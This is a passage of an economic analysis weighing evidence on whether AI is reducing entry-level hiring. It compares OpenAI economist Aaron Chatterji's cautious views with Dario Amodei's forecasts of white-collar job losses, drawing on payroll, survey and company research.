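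The main problem is that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing. Comparing them with firms that adopted later helps, but a company may buy AI tools because it is about to expand. The gains are also concentrated in the information sector. Even if AI helped these firms grow, they may have taken business from competitors, which then hired fewer people. The study is good evidence that heavy AI use and junior hiring can go together, but it can't show how AI has affected the total number of entry-level jobs.

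### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If employers are hiring fewer beginners for exposed jobs, more graduates should presumably be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu looked for this in the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. They chose summer because new graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. They found no significant increase in unemployment compared with the previous four summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

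Even so, graduates aren't doing well. Gaines cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure of 5.7% unemployment among recent graduates in June, compared with 4.1% for all workers. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over the last three years among young people without degrees, although their jobs are much less exposed to AI. That suggests at least part of the problem is a weak job market for young workers in general.

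The Stanford and unemployment results can both be right. If 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 were divided as in the ADP sample, 57 would be in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the less exposed ones. An 11% decline would reduce the 57 to about 51, and 10% growth would raise the 43 to about 47. The more exposed group would lose six jobs, but total employment in the age group would fall by only two, to 98. If those two people went back to school, they wouldn't appear in Fairlie and Wu's figures.

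The studies also measure different things. Fairlie and Wu look for a jump in 2026 compared with summers when the gap was already opening, according to the Stanford data. That makes a gradual decline harder for them to detect. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll records, so a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a modest increase.

Unemployment is the wrong measure for Chatterji's concern about training. A consulting firm that halves its analyst class will have fewer future partners even if every applicant it rejects finds work elsewhere. *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) cites newer, more relevant Census research, which found that graduates from the most AI-exposed tenth of college majors became less likely to find initial employment after ChatGPT's release.

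### Is "not certain" the right answer?

The researchers with the best-known evidence say AI may be part of the cause, and the SIEPR brief concludes only that the tough market for graduates "may be partly due to AI". Interest rates alone don't convincingly explain the gap, because it has kept widening and is linked to uses of AI that automate work. But the education results are consistent with AI's share being small.

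Chatterji is too cautious about the decline itself. He said the early-career market "might be softening", but both private payrolls and government records show a substantial fall in young people's employment in the most exposed work, driven by hiring. He also described much of the evidence beyond the Canaries study as "a little more correlational", which undersells Tucker's paper. It had been out since at least May and tests the interest-rate explanation directly. (The Stanford researchers released their revision on August 12, the day of his interview, so he was probably describing an earlier version.)

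### His advice to graduates

Chatterji says he starts with empathy when students are struggling to find work, and asks what they are trying to do, such as find an internship, get a job or go to graduate school. PYMNTS reported that at Sintra he suggested students think about which skills they want to develop and which employers they want to reach, and check which occupations are growing. He wants career advice to come from a better understanding of how jobs evolve "rather than being optimistic or pessimistic", The Star reported.

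Chatterji doesn't recommend a particular major. In the iCapital interview, he recalled a stereotype in South Asian families that a child could be either an engineer or a doctor, and said parents could never perfectly forecast which specialties would be in demand. He still thinks science and engineering are worth studying for the formal reasoning they teach, even for people who end up in other fields. But he thinks schools went too far in favoring them over the humanities. As AI makes more things possible, he expects the harder question to be what is worth doing, which he thinks the humanities prepare people to answer.

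This is sensible advice for a long career, but less useful for finding a first job. The research on exposed majors suggests that a student's choice of subject can matter a good deal at first, even if it matters less later. Occupation totals can also mislead beginners. The Economic Policy Institute found that 85% of young graduates work in occupations with strong recent employment growth, but an occupation can grow while hiring fewer newcomers. The number of software developers is at a record high, yet employment of young developers has fallen steeply. Figures broken down by age, such as those the Stanford team now updates every month, would be more useful to a graduate following Chatterji's advice.

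## How his position compares with Dario Amodei's warnings

Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's main rivals. In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk, and urged AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

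Chatterji doesn't appear to have responded to Amodei by name. His closest response is his remark that many predictions about unemployment haven't come true, so any comparison has to rely on statements the two men made separately.

### What the forecast implies

For unemployment to reach 20%, the upper end of Amodei's range, many experienced workers would have to lose their jobs along with entry-level workers. In a labor force of 170 million, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20% would put out about 27 million. If all of them came from the lost half of entry-level office jobs, the country would need to start with 20 million such jobs in the first case and 54 million in the second. Those 54 million would be over a third of all the jobs OpenAI's framework covers.

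The forecast's window runs to May 2030, so only its fastest version, in which all this happened within a year, is already wrong. But the remaining time isn't evidence that the forecast will come true. In the Canaries study's payroll records, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations has fallen by about 3% a year since ChatGPT came out. As a rough comparison, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from mid-2026 to be down by half by May 2030.

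It is fairer to judge Amodei's forecast from the date he first made it, because it can never be proved wrong if the start date moves each time he repeats it. In January 2026 he still gave the time range as one to five years. That November, according to Puri (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, he warned about the loss of "some" entry-level white-collar jobs over five years.

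### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

Amodei gives the reasons for his warnings in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He also agrees there that AI is probably not displacing jobs yet, though he is often read as saying that it is.

Amodei begins with farming. Early machines made farmers better at parts of their work. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, and farmers did more of what remained. Finally, machines such as combine harvesters did almost all the work and farm employment collapsed, but people found jobs in factories and later in offices. He thinks AI could follow the same course but "would bet pretty strongly against it."

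Amodei's main reason for concern is that AI, which he calls a "general labor substitute for humans", would also be good at the new jobs that automation normally creates. Displaced farmers, by contrast, could work in factories because farm machinery couldn't do factory jobs. Workers would also find it harder to move to similar jobs. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law requires much the same general abilities, so a graduate who can't get into one field can usually try another, but that won't help if AI disrupts all three at once.

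Speed makes the adjustment harder, though Amodei concedes that speed alone wouldn't stop the job market from recovering eventually. He also expects the gaps in AI's abilities to close quickly, because companies can collect the tasks a model fails at and train the next model on them. If he is right, work that people keep only because AI is bad at it won't be safe for long.

Amodei is less convincing when he argues that AI is advancing from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top, and could leave people of lower intellectual ability as an unemployed or very poorly paid "underclass". The evidence so far doesn't show this. The Stanford researchers found a divide by age, and a 23-year-old analyst has less experience than a 45-year-old one but is no less able. Younger workers can gain that experience if someone hires them.

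Amodei also addresses the argument from comparative advantage, which holds that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything, because AI would specialize where its lead was largest. He replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even tiny costs of dealing with humans could make the trade not worthwhile, and that wages could be very low even if it were. He doesn't consider that computing power might stay scarce, which would be a reason to leave some work to people.

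### His use of the Jevons paradox

In May 2026, at an event with JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, Amodei sounded much more like Chatterji. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

Fortune (2026) later described both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "admitting they were wrong". That description is too strong for Amodei. His January essay uses the same 90% example as the middle stage of the farming story, and he was betting that AI would go beyond that stage. At the May event he also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

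He connected the example to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits how much you can speed up the whole. If AI does its part almost instantly, the limit depends on the share of the original work that people still do:

maximum output per worker = 1 / share still done by people

If people do only 10% of a job, each worker can produce ten times as much, and at 1%, a hundred times as much. For employment to hold steady, customers would have to buy that much more, which is a far harder condition to meet than in the earlier example of a 10% saving. If wages are half of a firm's costs, cutting labor by 90% lowers the price by at most 45%, and few services would sell ten times as much at a little over half the price. The Jevons argument is therefore most convincing while AI does a modest share of a job, and Amodei expects that stage to be short.

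Amodei was gloomier the next month. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and adds in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage.

In September, Anthropic outlined how the US job market might change under three levels of AI disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that in one of these scenarios, a fifth of white-collar jobs could disappear over four years. That would exceed half the number of entry-level white-collar jobs, unless entry-level jobs make up over 40% of the total. But this is a scenario rather than a prediction like Amodei's.

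In his most recent comments, reported in early December in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, Amodei said employment risks may slow AI deployment in the United States, though he opposes a unilateral pause by the American industry. If those risks do slow deployment, his forecast of job losses could turn out wrong partly because people took it seriously.

### Where the two men disagree

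Chatterji and Amodei differ little about the present. Both say broad job loss hasn't happened yet, and both think AI is moving unusually fast. In a March 2025 interview, Chatterji agreed that it was moving much faster than earlier technological revolutions (D'Monte, 2025, *Still figuring out how AI will move through the economy*). Both also expect businesses to change more slowly than the technology.

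Amodei and Chatterji disagree about how much time that delay provides. Amodei says slow adoption will "merely buy us time", and not necessarily much, because startups will either help established companies adopt AI or take their business with far fewer workers. Chatterji expects AI to do some jobs entirely, but not "right away", and gives no date or number. This makes his position safer than Amodei's but harder to test. Anyone will be able to check Amodei's forecast by June 2030, while no particular unemployment rate would disprove Chatterji's prediction.

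*The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Tawil, 2026), sorts opinion into three camps. The "alarmed", including Amodei, expect AI to replace much white-collar labor over roughly a decade. The "patient" expect change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. Chatterji is closest to the excited. He told iCapital that people will need retraining for new professions that AI creates. Amodei would object that AI may be able to do that new work too, and Chatterji does not directly answer this objection in the interview.

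Chatterji comes closest to answering Amodei when he says that people want to deal with people. He said successful financial advisers are emphasizing the human side of their work, and that friends of his want "a therapist for my money" more than stock tips. Amodei is skeptical that this applies even to therapists. He writes that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI, and that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than her care providers'. One family's experience is weak evidence of how many patients would give up their doctors. But Richmond's framework also doesn't count a general preference for human contact as protection, so Chatterji's own team is stricter on this point than he is.

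Chatterji and Amodei both worry about entry-level workers in the same industries. Chatterji fears that law and consulting firms will stop training their future leaders, which assumes that the firms will still need leaders. He sees AI as a complement to experienced workers, while Amodei thinks experience protects people only until AI reaches their level. Better training and incentives to hire juniors could solve the problem Chatterji describes, but they would do much less about the one Amodei describes.

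Their remedies differ accordingly. Chatterji has promoted training, certification and matching workers with employers. Amodei also supports training grants and job matching, and both men want better data. Amodei also supports tax incentives for companies to retain staff, and wage insurance, which would pay people the difference when they have to take a lower-paying job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he would add long-term income support, possibly a universal basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered the remedies in the January essay more worthwhile than the warnings.

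### What their colleagues say

In 2025, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, responded to Amodei's forecast by asking for evidence. He thought a shortage of talented people was holding companies back, and that almost any company in Silicon Valley would say it needed more engineers. His request was reasonable, but current hiring plans can't show whether Amodei is right about what employers will do once AI is much better.

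Altman himself warned in June 2025 that entry-level roles were at serious risk. In May 2026 he said he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now" and was delighted to be wrong, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. That same week, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor on a very large scale.

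Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, reads the current data much as Chatterji does. In July 2026 he published an essay summarizing 18 months of the company's research (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). He found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

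McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". Every occupation in the O*NET database includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and users who know more about a subject succeed more often and recover better from the model's mistakes. These gaps hold back automation and make the people who can fill them more valuable.

Lichtenberg thinks these findings undercut Amodei's idea of a general labor substitute. They count against the view that AI is already such a substitute, but Amodei didn't claim that. The disagreement is over whether the gaps will last. A Chinese account of the essay, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), suggests two signs to watch for: unemployment rising in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, and human expertise becoming less valuable when people work with AI agents. McCrory acknowledges that standard economic models produce much more extreme outcomes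 if AI begins to automate innovation.

He also accepts that young people are finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but notes that the US job market has cooled more since 2022 than in any other period without a recession, and such slowdowns tend to hurt beginners first. An Anthropic study summarized by the commentator Solis found that, from 2024, workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to find jobs in highly exposed occupations. The evidence is modest, but the timing fits the later start date that the Stanford researchers gave in their reply to the interest-rate argument.

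### Commercial incentives

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, isn't convinced by Amodei's warning, according to *Business Insider* (2026), MIT's notice of an interview he gave in April. Tawil counts him among the patient and quotes him as saying that neither economic theory nor the data support "exuberant forecasts" of large productivity gains from generative AI soon. That challenges Amodei's premise, because employers are unlikely to replace half their junior staff with a technology that barely raises productivity.

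Amodei's motives are open to question, because a warning that AI could replace half of junior office workers also advertises the AI. He knows that critics accuse him of hype, and replies that they should consider what happens if the warnings are right. He has also proposed a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from using their models would go to the government for redistribution. He points out that this would be against his economic interest. That is some evidence of sincerity, though limited, since he gives up much less by proposing a tax than he would by paying it.

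OpenAI has just as much reason to reassure people, because calm voters and politicians are less likely to demand new taxes or limits on AI deployment. It advertised Chatterji's September 2025 talk at its *Virtual Event* with the line "How AI creates more jobs, better work, and new careers", which is more optimistic than what he went on to say about call centers and remote work.

Both companies were also preparing to go public in 2026, at valuations of up to $1 trillion, according to Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs*. That could explain why their chief executives sounded more optimistic in May, but it doesn't easily explain why Amodei went back to warning of enduring job loss in June. Investors may like to hear that AI can replace expensive labor, while voters may not, so readers can find a commercial motive for almost anything either company says about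 jobs. Government statistics can test claims about current unemployment but can't yet test the forecasts, so readers have more reason to discount the forecasts because of the forecasters' interests.
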